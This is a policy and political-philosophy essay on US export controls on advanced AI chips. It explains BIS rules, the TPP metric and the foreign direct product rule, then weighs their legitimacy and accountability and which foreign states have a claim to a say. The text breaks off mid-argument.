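# Legitimacy and Inclusion in International Controls on Advanced AI Chips

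## How governments restrict access to AI chips

An export control is a government rule that sets conditions on sending goods, software or technology out of a country, or on passing them on once they are abroad. Since October 2022, the United States has used export controls to decide which countries and companies may obtain advanced AI chips, the processors on which developers train and run large AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and administers these controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Japan and the Netherlands have their own controls on some of the machines that chip factories need. Most of the other governments whose companies and universities want the chips have no vote on these rules and no agreed right to be consulted.

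China is the main target. In *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), BIS restated its concern that advanced chips could help China modernise its armed forces, improve the calculations used in weapons design and run surveillance programmes that violate human rights. But a chip that cannot legally be exported to China directly can still get there through a reseller in a third country. Officials call this diversion, which means transferring a controlled item to a user or country not authorised to have it. Rules about China now affect buyers in Brazil and Thailand because officials want to prevent diversion.

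### A supply chain split among a few countries

Most of the arithmetic in a large AI model consists of multiplying two numbers and adding a third, repeated an enormous number of times. A general-purpose processor does this slowly. An AI chip has many units that do it in parallel, memory fast enough to keep them supplied with data, and links that let thousands of chips work on one task. According to the American company Nvidia, the memory on its H100 data-centre chip moves 3.35 terabytes of data a second, and the main link to other chips carries 900 gigabytes a second. Graphics processors like the H100 are the best-known AI chips, but BIS also controls tensor processing units, neural processors and custom-built accelerators, so manufacturers can't avoid the controls by calling a chip something else.

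No country makes such a chip alone. Nvidia designs the H100 in the United States. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) supplies the manufacturing process, which puts 80 billion transistors on each chip, according to *NVIDIA H100 Tensor Core GPU*, a datasheet from PNY, which sells Nvidia's products. South Korean companies produce much of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. Dutch and Japanese firms build the lithography machines that print circuit patterns on silicon, and American firms supply other essential equipment and design software. Each step requires very expensive plants and skills developed over decades, so buyers have few alternatives if the current suppliers refuse them.

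The political scientist Sojun Park (2026) argues in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* that Washington cannot slow China's development much without the allies that make memory chips and manufacturing equipment. Those allies also depend on the United States. A leading chip factory in Taiwan or South Korea can hardly operate without American software and tools, which is the basis for BIS's claim to control foreign-made chips. China has worked for decades towards a semiconductor industry that needs neither. BIS therefore controls chipmaking machines as well as chips, reasoning that a country able to make its own advanced chips has another way of obtaining them.

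### How BIS measures a chip

A rule about "advanced" chips needs a number, and the American one is total processing performance, or TPP. BIS introduced it in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), after companies complained that they could not tell how to calculate the earlier measure or even what counted as an "operation". The current definition appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

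TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-and-add operations, in trillions per second. The factor of 2 is there because the industry conventionally counts the multiplication and the addition separately, so "2 × MacTOPS" usually equals the speed on the manufacturer's datasheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process, so multiplying speed by bit length allows speeds at different levels of precision to be compared on one scale. If a chip offers several bit lengths, the highest resulting TPP counts.

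For the H100 the sum takes three steps.

1. Nvidia lists a peak of 3,958 trillion operations per second for 8-bit numbers on the SXM version, the more powerful of the two models on its specification sheet.
2. That figure assumes "sparsity", a technique in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation and so doubles its nominal speed. BIS counts only dense calculations, without the skipping. Nvidia's datasheet puts the speed without sparsity at half, which is 1,979.
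3. 1,979 × 8 bits gives a TPP of 15,832.

The 16-bit figures give the same TPP, since half of 1,979 is 989.5 and 989.5 × 16 is 15,832. At 64 bits, the chip performs 67 trillion operations a second, which gives a TPP of only 4,288, but BIS uses the higher result. The H100's TPP is therefore more than three times the main control threshold of 4,800. The other model on the sheet, the H100 NVL, has a TPP of about 13,400.

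TPP measures a chip's theoretical peak arithmetic performance. It leaves out memory and the links between chips, which both matter a lot in practice, and a buyer could in principle avoid a limit on single chips by connecting many smaller ones. BIS has added rules to cover these gaps. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 falls under the same control if its performance per square millimetre of silicon is high enough, and BIS has controlled high-bandwidth memory separately since December 2024.

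### One sale, step by step

Suppose a Malaysian company orders a thousand H100s from a Taiwanese server maker for a data centre near Kuala Lumpur. Neither company is American, and the chips don't have to enter the United States.

Nvidia sends the finished design to TSMC, where the chip faces its first American check. When a factory or packaging company wants to ship a logic chip made with roughly the last decade's manufacturing technology (the "16/14 nanometer node" or below), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumes that it is a controlled data-centre chip. The factory can rebut the presumption, for instance with a datasheet from a BIS-approved designer or by attesting that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. BIS presented these procedures in January 2025 as a way to help factories and packagers comply with the law, but they also make it harder for customers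 to understate the power of the chips they order. The presumption is correct for the H100, because the figures Nvidia publishes put it well above the control threshold.

The server firm now has the chips and a Malaysian customer. Why should American law have any bearing on what it does next? The answer is the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to goods made abroad with specified US technology or equipment. In the version for advanced computing, as the Bureau of Industry and Security words it, a foreign-made chip can come under US jurisdiction in either of two ways:

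- The chip is the direct product of listed technology or software that is itself subject to US export controls. American chip-design software is an obvious example.
- The chip comes from a plant that is, or has a "major component" that is, the direct product of listed US technology or software.

The second test is very broad, because one essential tool on the production line can be enough to meet it. A major component means any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. The equipment can be built anywhere, so long as it derives from the listed American technology. The rule also covers servers that contain the chip, and it applies to goods "destined to any location worldwide".

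Whether an item under US jurisdiction needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Destination usually comes first. BIS sorts countries into lettered groups according to the concerns they raise or the arrangements they belong to. For chips, the most important groups are D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology) and D:5 (countries under a US arms embargo, including China). Shipments of advanced AI chips to countries in any of these groups generally need a licence. Shipments to Malaysia do too, because BIS named it with four other countries in the November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*.

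So the Taiwanese seller must apply to BIS before it ships to Kuala Lumpur, whatever the laws of Taiwan and Malaysia require. If a French company had ordered the same chips for a data centre in Lyon, they would still have been under American jurisdiction, but the destination would not have triggered a licence requirement. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) notes that BIS dropped the worldwide licence requirement of the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule but kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule. BIS can therefore bring a new country under the licence requirement without first extending its jurisdiction. The change took effect for Malaysian buyers on the day of publication.

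Whether a seller needs a licence can depend more on who the buyer is than on where the chips are going. If the Lyon data centre belonged to a company headquartered in China, the seller would need a licence after all. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and other bodies that it considers a security or foreign-policy concern, and exporters need a licence to send them the goods that each listing covers. In October 2023, BIS listed two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, a total of 13 entities. Factories that made chips for them then needed a US licence to hand over the finished chips, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains.

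BIS decides licence applications under a separate licence review policy. It refuses them by default under a "presumption of denial", while "case-by-case" review has no default outcome. In January 2026, BIS moved some exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review (Federal Register, 2026). The change applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and the H100 is within both limits. The exporter must also meet several conditions, including testing by an independent American laboratory and a cap on shipments to China at half the number sold to customers in the United States. The easier policy covers only chips exported from the United States, so the Taiwanese firm in the example would still face a presumption of denial if it sent its H100s straight to Shanghai.

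The controls still apply after delivery. If the Malaysian company later resells its servers to another company in Malaysia, that is a "transfer (in-country)" in BIS's terms and may need a separate licence. But the controls long did not cover renting out the chips over the internet. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (Wiley Rein, 2026) traces this gap to an advisory opinion of January 2009, in which BIS concluded that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. A Chinese company could therefore use a chip in Malaysia that it could not have imported. The November 2026 rule narrows this route for data centres that give such companies access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s.

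A Taiwanese or Malaysian firm that ignored US export controls would take a serious commercial risk. BIS can put foreign companies on the Entity List or temporarily prohibit exports to them, and a firm whose business is trading American-designed chips would struggle to survive either measure.

### From October 2022 to November 2026

- October 7, 2022: BIS restricts China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools and creates the first foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022).
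- July 23, 2023: Japan adds advanced lithography and other chipmaking equipment to its control list.
- October 2023: BIS adopts TPP and extends the chip licence requirement from China to country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5.
- September 2024: The Netherlands adds advanced lithography equipment to its own list.
- December 2, 2024: BIS adds controls on high-bandwidth memory and on more chipmaking equipment.
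- January 15, 2025: The Bureau of Industry and Security publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted all countries into three groups.
- January 16, 2025: BIS publishes its rule on checks by chip factories and packagers.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- January 15, 2026: BIS opens case-by-case review for some chip exports from the United States to China.
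- May 2026: The US government issues guidance on chips bound for Chinese-headquartered companies outside China.
- November 19, 2026: The rule on remote access and five named countries takes effect and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend towards wider controls, but says it has advanced "in fits and starts". The two main changes in 2026 show this unevenness. In January, BIS made it easier to get approval to export chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 to China, the country the controls target. Ten months later, it imposed a licence requirement on five other countries that it considered to pose a high risk of diversion.

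### In what sense this is an international regime

Governments restrict access to AI chips mainly through national law, most of it American. The American rules apply abroad because American technology is used almost everywhere in the supply chain. An international regime usually means a set of rules that several states have accepted, often by treaty, but no such treaty exists for AI chips. In nuclear non-proliferation, the standard example of a regime, most states have signed a treaty that limits what they may do, and they can appeal to its text when they think another party has broken it.

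Supplier countries also coordinate their controls to some extent. Park reports that Japan restricted its equipment exports after American persuasion, despite worries among some policymakers and business leaders in Tokyo about Beijing's reaction and the loss of Chinese customers. The Japanese and Dutch governments each acted through a national control list. Members of an older body, the Wassenaar Arrangement, agree on common lists of sensitive goods, but the arrangement is voluntary and leaves licensing to each member. One commenter on the American rules warned the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that a unilateral approach would alienate allies and trading partners. BIS replied in October 2023 that it had revised the controls in light of public comments, its own experience and "discussions with allies". Washington chooses which governments to consult, however, and sets the terms.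 Fuller arrangements, with common rules and a voice for more states, remain proposals.

The term "international regime" therefore fits chip controls loosely, because they are national rules that affect nearly every country and are backed by a few suppliers whose actions partly align. The Bureau of Industry and Security itself refers to a U.S. regime. Among the consequences it may consider for countries that tolerate evasion of the November 2026 rule, it lists "downgrading the country's status in the U.S. export control regime", a status that countries can have and lose without having joined the regime.

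## What legitimacy and accountability mean for a control regime

A government can lose standing in a system of controls that it never joined. Whether Washington has the right to run such a system is a question of legitimacy. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, call an institution legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, which includes making rules and penalizing those who break them. It is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it has that right. Their paper is about the normative sense, and what would give a body such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) the right to rule.

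### Legality, effectiveness and belief

Both kinds of legitimacy differ from legality and effectiveness. A control is legal if the government that issued it had the power to do so under its own law, and effective if it keeps chips away from the users it targets. The AI Diffusion Rule was an extreme case of a control that was legal in form but had no effect. On May 13, 2025, two days before the rule was due to take effect, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told officials not to enforce it, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), a law firm's note to clients. The rule remained formally in place for another eighteen months but stopped no shipments.

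The November 2026 rule may be legal without being rightful. BIS singled out Malaysia, Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand for the new licence requirement because it sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. The rule exempts companies headquartered in the United States if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Congress may well have given BIS the power to make that distinction. But a Malaysian company with a clean record can still ask what entitles BIS to treat it as a greater risk than an American company operating in Malaysia, and US law can't settle that question for people who had no part in making the law. Similarly, a Brazilian minister might agree that BIS acted lawfully but deny that it had rightful authority to regulate a sale from Taiwan to Brazil.

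A control can work even if no one abroad considers it legitimate, so compliance is poor evidence of that belief. The Taiwanese server maker in the earlier example would probably comply even if its directors thought the rule outrageous, because the firm can't do without American-designed chips. Governments are under pressure too, since BIS may consider penalties, including import restrictions, for countries that tolerate evasion.

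A control regime can be effective and still be wrong. A total ban on chips for Thailand might end diversion through the country, but it would harm every Thai hospital and university that had nothing to do with the diversion. The public can also be mistaken about whether a control is justified. If BIS had solid but secret evidence against a network of resellers, its restrictions might be fully justified even if people in the resellers' country, who had not seen the evidence, considered them bullying.

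### Participation, process and results

In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (1998), the political scientist Fritz Scharpf draws on Abraham Lincoln's phrases "government by the people" and "government for the people" to give two reasons why people should obey decisions they dislike. The first, which he calls input-oriented, is that a decision originates in the preferences of the people it binds. The second, output-oriented reason is that it serves their common interest and solves problems that individuals, markets and voluntary cooperation cannot.

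Input and output legitimacy can conflict. Consensus gives a decision strong input legitimacy, because those who agreed to it have little reason to complain later. But when interests diverge, seeking consensus may block every effective solution. Majority rule gets more done, but Scharpf argues that a minority has reason to accept it only if the majority gives some weight to the minority's welfare, which requires a sense of belonging together. The states that make, buy and restrict chips have little sense of belonging together.

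Scharpf also gives an example from central banking of the difficulty that chip controls raise. The German Bundesbank's interest-rate policy might be legitimate in Germany but cause unemployment in France, where nobody had authorised it. Similarly, American voters can authorise a chip licensing rule but not its effects on people in Jakarta.

In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, the political scientist Vivien Schmidt calls the process between participation and results "throughput". It includes how well officials work, whether they answer for their decisions, how much outsiders can see and how open officials are to consultation. In chip licensing, that would cover how long an application takes and whether similar applicants get similar answers.

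In *Is There a Deficit of Throughput Legitimacy in the EU?*, Schmidt (2019) mainly argues that process affects legitimacy differently from participation and results. Good results can partly make up for thin participation, and participation can partly make up for mediocre results. She considers good process indispensable but says it cannot make up for a lack of either, whereas corrupt or biased process discredits both. The European Commission under Jacques Santer negotiated successfully in the run-up to the euro, but that work was overshadowed by a scandal over a commissioner who gave her own dentist a large contract for HIV research. If Schmidt is right, faster and clearer licensing will not lead a government that had no say in a harmful rule to accept it, and a single licence granted as a political favour could discredit a good rule.

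### Buchanan and Keohane's standard

Buchanan and Keohane look for a standard that people with different ideas of justice could share. They set it below full justice because people disagree about what justice requires, and because progress towards justice needs working institutions, so refusing to support any that are imperfect would be self-defeating. Legitimacy is still a strong claim, because it implies that people have a reason to comply with an institution's rules, or at least not to obstruct them, even when they dislike a particular rule. Someone who joins a club and agrees to follow its rules has such a reason. Malaysia has made no such agreement, so its reason to comply would have to come from somewhere else.

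The two scholars meant their standard for multilateral bodies, whose design and major actions require the consent of states. Applying it to BIS, an agency of one state, extends it beyond that use. Keohane also extended the standard in a later lecture, adapting it to places that lack both strong government and a genuine democratic public.

Buchanan and Keohane first consider state consent and argue that it is not sufficient for legitimacy, because many governments violate their citizens' rights and so have no legitimacy to pass on. They also reject requiring every state's consent, because that would give tyrannies a veto. A defender of the veto can reply that it protects weak states from strong ones. Buchanan and Keohane answer that powerful states generally threaten weak ones more by acting outside multilateral institutions than by dominating those institutions from within. This is a good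 argument against a universal veto, but it does little to justify unilateral chip controls.

The consent of democracies matters more. Buchanan and Keohane presume an institution illegitimate if it lacks the continuing consent of democratic states that respect their citizens' rights, but they don't think such consent is enough. A weak democracy may have no real choice, as with the WTO, where staying out is very costly. Officials also make many decisions that voters barely influence. And democratic governments answer to their own citizens, so a group of rich democracies could all consent to an arrangement that harms the world's poorest people.

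Buchanan and Keohane think global democracy cannot be a requirement for legitimacy at present. The world has no political structure through which its whole population could control an institution, and no worldwide public that regularly debates common problems. A federation of existing states would not solve this, because many of those states are undemocratic.

Buchanan and Keohane instead propose three substantive criteria. The first, minimal moral acceptability, means that an institution must not persist in serious injustice, above all in violating the least controversial human rights, such as physical security, liberty and subsistence. Most chip controls probably meet this criterion, since a university that cannot buy H100s loses something valuable but none of those rights. Buchanan and Keohane also warn against "duty dumping", the assumption that an institution must provide something merely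 because it could. By their reasoning, the United States does not owe everyone chips just because American companies design them.

Comparative benefit is a more demanding standard that requires the institution to provide benefits people could not otherwise obtain. Its legitimacy is in doubt if a feasible alternative would do significantly better without excessive transition costs. A critic can therefore accept that chip controls slow dangerous military projects but object that a more consultative arrangement would slow them just as much and harm bystanders less.

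An institution has integrity only if its conduct roughly matches the goals and procedures it professes. The United Nations' Oil-for-Food Program let Iraq, while under sanctions, sell $64.2 billion of oil to pay for humanitarian goods, and more than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his associates. In a less extreme case, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) relaxed its lending conditions in the 1990s for countries with rich and powerful patrons. BIS would fail in the same way if it justified licences by diversion risk but went easier on governments that had pleased the White House. The exemption for American-headquartered companies raises a milder doubt, because it fits that justification only if American ownership or monthly reporting lowers the risk.

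The more fully an institution meets these three criteria, the stronger its claim to legitimacy. Buchanan and Keohane accept that an institution that fails one or two of them may still be legitimate in extraordinary circumstances, if no acceptable alternative exists and the institution is able and willing to correct the failure.

Outsiders can seldom check any of this, so the standard also requires officials to give public reasons for their most consequential decisions, in time for critics to respond. Officials must also release enough information for outsiders to challenge the institution's goals and the choice of people it answers to. An institution that persistently refuses is presumed illegitimate, much as a buyer has reason to suspect a used car if the dealer won't let a mechanic inspect it. One model the two scholars suggest adapting is "notice and comment", in which an agency publishes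 a proposed rule and considers responses before adopting it. In November 2026, BIS instead put its rule into effect on publication and then gave the public 60 days to comment.

Security controls need some secrecy, because an agency that explains how it detects smugglers helps them avoid detection. Buchanan and Keohane's presumption in favour of openness is strong but rebuttable, so it allows this. BIS could reasonably protect its sources, such as people who inform on a listed country's resellers, and still publish its criteria so that the country can learn how to get off the list.

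### Who may hold power to account

Accountability is narrower than legitimacy. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane 2005) defines it as the right of some actors to hold others to a standard, judge them by it and impose sanctions if they fall short. This requires a standard, information and a sanction. A government that learns from a newspaper that BIS has ignored its own criteria has the first two, but without a sanction it can only complain. Retaliating against another state's export controls may constrain that state, but it isn't accountability, because the two states have no agreed standard and neither accepts the other's authority to judge.

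Grant and Keohane distinguish two models of who is entitled to hold power to account. In the delegation model, it is those who entrusted officials with the power. BIS answers to the president and Congress, who answer to American voters. In the participation model, it is the people whom the decisions affect. The World Bank faces both expectations, since its largest shareholders expect it to answer to them, while it writes in its own publications about empowering the poor. An American senator who calls BIS accountable and a Thai minister who calls it unaccountable may both be right, because they have different models in mind.

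Delegation works best when it is clear whom to blame. BIS (2026) made this less clear by announcing that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the November rule. People also disagree about whether a say should go to everyone affected by a decision or only to those bound by it. If every effect gave people a right to take part, anyone who buys petrol could join the deliberations of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation. Grant and Keohane want elements of both models.

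They identify seven mechanisms of accountability in world politics. The last column gives a possible counterpart in chip controls.

| Mechanism | Who holds power to account | Cost to the power-holder | Possible counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Superiors in the organisation | Damaged career | BIS's leadership disciplines a licensing officer |
| Supervisory | States overseeing a multilateral body | Limits on action, loss of office | Members dismiss the head of a future chip authority |
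| Fiscal | Funders | Smaller budget | Congress cuts an agency's funds |
| Legal | Courts | Anything from reduced authority to criminal penalties | A judge strikes down an unlawful rule |
| Market | Investors and consumers | Dearer capital, lost sales | Buyers switch to chips from another country |
| Peer | Similar organisations | Loss of cooperation | A supplier state declines to align its controls |
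| Public reputational | Peers and the wider public | Loss of prestige | Governments publicly condemn a restriction |

The first four mechanisms depend mainly on delegation and the other three on some form of participation. Only peer and reputational pressure consistently apply to a powerful democracy from outside, and they are weak. In 2003 France, Germany and Russia denied the legitimacy of the American attack on Iraq but could do little to punish the United States for it. Domestic elections don't make up for this weakness and can make it worse, since a government that serves its own voters well may harm foreigners in doing so. Grant and Keohane think information is probably the easiest part of accountability to improve and sanctions the weakest, because those who would punish the powerful need power themselves.

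### A wise club and a deadlocked assembly

Suppose three supplier states form a club that controls every advanced chip. Its officials refuse buyers with proven links to weapons programmes, treat like cases alike and quickly approve hospitals and universities anywhere. They publish nothing and listen to nobody outside the club. The results are excellent, but only members can know that. A Thai university that officials mistake for a front company cannot correct the error, and its government can't tell whether a refusal is sound or a favour to a member's own industry.

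The members have a serious defence, which is that they can act within days and that each additional participant is another possible source of leaks. If the alternative were unrestricted sale to weapons laboratories, Buchanan and Keohane's allowance for extraordinary circumstances might apply to the club for a while. But that allowance depends on some prospect of correction, and officials who hear from no one outside the club will miss many of their own errors.

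Now imagine an assembly of 150 states, each with a veto, that publishes every document and hears every objection. Delegates spend two years arguing over which buyers count as dangerous, while smugglers deliver thousands of chips to a weapons programme. The assembly has nearly full input legitimacy, but it fails on comparative benefit because it does not do the job that justified creating it. Its defenders could say that the deadlock reflects honest disagreement about danger, which three governments have no right to settle for everyone. That argument is persuasive for borderline buyers, but much less so when a single veto protects a transfer that almost every delegate considers dangerous, and the people the weapons threaten also have a stake.

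While such transfers continue, the assembly has a weaker claim to obedience than the club, since Buchanan and Keohane's basic reason for treating an institution's rules as binding is that it provides benefits. The club's claim is provisional, but its fault is easier to fix. It could publish criteria and hear complaints without giving anyone a veto, whereas the assembly would have to take away states' vetoes. If the club can ignore complaints without consequence, however, outsiders have little reason to trust it for long.

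### Five tests

The theories and the two cases suggest five tests for a real control. Each is a matter of degree, and all five apply only if the control helps prevent dangerous transfers.

1. Participation: can the governments and buyers that a control restricts put their case before the decision, and must officials respond? A hearing goes some way towards this, and a vote goes further.
2. Stated criteria: do the deciding governments publish their grounds precisely enough for a restricted country to know what would change the result?
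3. Reasons: do they explain how the criteria apply to that country, withholding only what security requires?
4. Review: can someone other than the original decision-maker re-examine the decision and change it?
5. Benefit to outsiders: are people in the excluded states better off than under a feasible alternative, counting both the chips they lose and the dangers from which the control protects them?

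## Which states have a claim to a say

The participation test assumes that a government facing chip controls is entitled to put its case before the decision is made. American officials could reasonably ask why, since nobody expects them to consult Brazil about US income tax. The three main answers, which favour different countries, are based on how much a decision affects people, whether it coerces them, and the equal legal standing of states.

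### The argument from being affected

Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace the idea to a maxim in the law code of the emperor Justinian and its modern version to the political scientist Robert Dahl. Applied to chips, the argument is:

1. People should be able to influence decisions that affect their vital interests.
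2. Refusing a country advanced AI chips affects the vital interests of people who live there.
3. Those people, or a government acting for them, should therefore be able to influence the refusal.

A sceptic could reject the second premise because nobody needs an H100 to live a decent life. One possible reply uses the test in *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice* (Warren, 2017), which counts only effects on people's ability to govern their own lives and develop their capacities. The more serious those effects are, the stronger the claim to a say. On that test, a refusal that stops hospitals from running diagnostic software probably counts, while one that slows an online shop's product recommendations does not.

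The first premise is harder to defend, because almost every decision affects almost everyone somehow. Dahl recalled a Latin American friend who suggested, half seriously, that his compatriots should take part in American elections. The political theorist Robert Goodin accepted a conclusion of this kind in an influential 2007 article. Officials can't find out whom a decision will affect before choosing who makes it, because the effects depend on what is decided. If BIS refuses chips to Thailand, Thai hospitals may lose. If it approves them and smugglers divert some, the people harmed may be in a country that the chips help to threaten. Goodin therefore included everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. Fung and Gray report that this gives everyone in the world a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them. *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos*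 (Owen 2012) defends a narrower version that includes only the people a decision actually affects.

Warren's limit to essential interests makes Goodin's conclusion less extreme, but another objection remains. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined four men who propose to the same woman. Her choice matters enormously to all of them, yet none should get a vote on it. Warren replies that the principle exists to protect self-determination, so it can't justify letting suitors choose a woman's husband. *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle* (Stilz 2024) extends the objection to organisations. Harvard turned down 35,315 applicants in 2016, and Stilz thinks it was entitled to do so without giving them a say, provided it did not discriminate unjustly. If a university can have such a right, so can a political community, and American officials could claim one over chips.

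Stilz accepts that decision-makers must consider the interests of the people they affect, but she denies that this always requires giving those people influence over the result. If factories in Peru polluted the air in Bolivia, for example, a joint vote could let 30 million Peruvians keep the factories running against the wishes of 10 million Bolivians. Stilz suggests that an international commission might treat the Bolivians more fairly if it heard both sides and let them contest its rulings, but gave neither direct influence over the decision. A vote on chip licences could be unfair in the same way, because the countries that want chips may greatly outnumber those that diverted chips would endanger.

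A right to be heard is therefore easier to defend than a right to vote. Officials would have to hear, consider and answer a country's case, but they would still make the decision. Stilz would not call this the all-affected principle, because a benevolent king could do the same for his subjects while holding all the power. Fung and Gray use the term more broadly and count standing to speak as a form of influence.

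Some critics doubt that being affected by a decision gives anyone a right to take part in it. *Why the all-affected principle is groundless* examines five possible reasons, including the protection of interests and fairness, and concludes that none of them grounds a right to inclusion in democratic decisions. A hearing is easier to justify than a right to inclusion. If officials have a duty not to harm people without good reason, they have to find out what harm they are doing, and BIS can't know how a hospital in Chiang Mai uses its servers unless someone there can tell it.

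### Does refusing to sell coerce anyone?

The all-subjected principle is narrower. It gives a say to everyone bound or coerced by a rule, however little the rule affects their interests. The closest philosophical debate concerns immigration. In *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, Abizadeh (2008) argues from two premises:

1. Democracy requires the state to justify its coercive power to everyone over whom it exercises that power, by letting them take part in the political process behind it.
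2. Border controls exercise coercive power over foreigners as well as citizens.

Abizadeh concludes that no democracy has a right to control its borders unilaterally. Foreigners must either share control or have a voice in the institutions that delegate it to the state. Their say need not be equal, and Abizadeh suggests giving little say to foreigners for whom entry has little value and much more to those who need to enter to have an adequate range of options in life.

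David Miller disputes the second premise in *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* (2010) by distinguishing coercion from prevention. A robber who says "your money or your life" forces the victim to do a particular thing, while a border guard stops people from doing one thing and leaves them free to do others. Miller argues that prevention may restrict freedom but need not undermine autonomy, and that it gives nobody a right to take part in the decision.

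Most of the exchange turns on examples, which Abizadeh (2010), in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion*, answers one by one:

- Jane tells Peter that she won't come with him if he chooses a certain Thai restaurant. Miller says that this rules out an option without coercing Peter. Abizadeh agrees, but says that border guards use force. If Jane threatened to kill or imprison Peter for going there, she would be coercing him even if every other restaurant in town stayed open.
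- A Scottish landowner threatens to have anyone who lands on his remote island shot. Most people have no wish to go there, so Miller doubts that the threat coerces them. Abizadeh replies that most people have no wish to commit murder either, yet the law against murder is coercive and needs democratic justification.
- A householder keeps out an obnoxious neighbour by force, and Miller points out that he owes the neighbour no democratic justification. Abizadeh agrees that he needn't hold a vote at the front door, but thinks the people subject to the law of trespass should have a part in making it.

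Abizadeh has the stronger argument about what counts as a threat, since a law can coerce people by forbidding things as well as by commanding them. It is less clear that every threat creates a right to participate. A tourist who shoplifts in New York risks jail, but few people think tourists should vote on New York's theft laws. *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders* limits the right to participate to people who are coerced involuntarily and indefinitely.

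Suppose an American company wants to ship chips from Texas to a laboratory in Shanghai, and BIS refuses a licence. The law mainly threatens the American seller, whose owners and managers can generally vote in American elections. The laboratory loses a supplier, but the refusal doesn't threaten its staff with punishment. They would risk prosecution if they conspired to smuggle the chips out, much as the tourist would for stealing. So even on Abizadeh's view of coercion, a refusal to sell alone gives the laboratory a much weaker claim to a say than a migrant has when stopped by a border guard.

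### A sale between two other countries

The case of the Taiwanese company that wants to sell servers to a Malaysian one is different, because both parties are foreign and both want the sale. Abizadeh's definition of a threat has four conditions, and under the foreign direct product rule the seller's position meets all of them:

1. BIS has announced that it may penalise the company for shipping without a licence.
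2. The company would rather lose the sale than make it and suffer the penalty.
3. BIS makes the threat in order to give the company a reason not to ship.
4. The company believes that BIS can and will carry out the threat.

To count as coercion, the threat must also invade the autonomy of the company, or strictly of the people who run it. Abizadeh says that a threat of physical force is enough, as is one that leaves people without adequate options. Being put on the Entity List looks by itself rather like Jane refusing to come to dinner, since it mostly means that others stop supplying the company. But the law student Shivam Kumar argues in Völkerrechtsblog's *Rationed Intelligence* (2026) that exclusion from American software, customers and banks would threaten the survival of most global technology companies. Deliberately violating American export law is also a crime that can lead to prison,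 so a Taiwanese director who shipped without a licence might have to avoid travelling to the United States. There is therefore a good case that the threat is coercive on either ground.

Miller could reply that BIS still only prevents one kind of sale, since the company can ship the same servers to France. In *Crimmigration and the Ethics of Migration*, Mendoza (2020) explains that Miller's distinction depends on leaving people such alternatives. But Miller's case for border controls doesn't easily extend to export controls like these. In *Controlling Immigration in the Name of Self-Determination*, Miller describes control of entry as a central part of a state's sovereignty, and a state that turns migrants away is controlling its own territory. When BIS blocks a shipment from Taiwan to Malaysia, it is controlling trade between two other territories, each with its own government.

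An argument from freedom of association has the same problem. Wellman, in *The Democratic Case for Open Borders*, appeals to that freedom in answering Abizadeh, and it extends naturally to trade, so Americans may choose their own trading partners. But it doesn't let them choose Taiwan's, just as Harvard's freedom to reject an applicant doesn't let it forbid Yale to admit her.

The best defence of the rule is that the Taiwanese company benefits from American technology and so must accept American conditions. This argument has some force when the company knows the conditions in advance, but less when BIS adds them after the company has built its factories around American equipment, and when hardly any other supplier exists. The company can avoid the rule only by leaving the industry, so it is subject to the rule involuntarily and for as long as it stays in business.

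The all-subjected principle thus gives the strongest claim to countries whose companies BIS regulates from abroad, such as Taiwan and Malaysia. Warren objects that an approach based on subjection ignores much of what people need to govern themselves in an interdependent world. A country could lose nearly all access to AI chips without any of its companies being subject to foreign law, and the principle would then give it almost no claim to a say. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, also find serious difficulties in even the best version of the principle. They suggest treating coercion as one of the ways a decision can affect people.

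### Equal states and the right to development

The third argument is about states, and Kumar makes it directly against chip controls. Kumar's main target is the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule, but the reasoning also applies to the November 2026 rule:

1. Under the UN Charter, all states are sovereign equals, and each is entitled to pursue its own economic future.
2. The United States uses its security preferences to ration chips that other countries need for development.
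3. Other states should therefore take part in setting the criteria, and should be able to have decisions reviewed.

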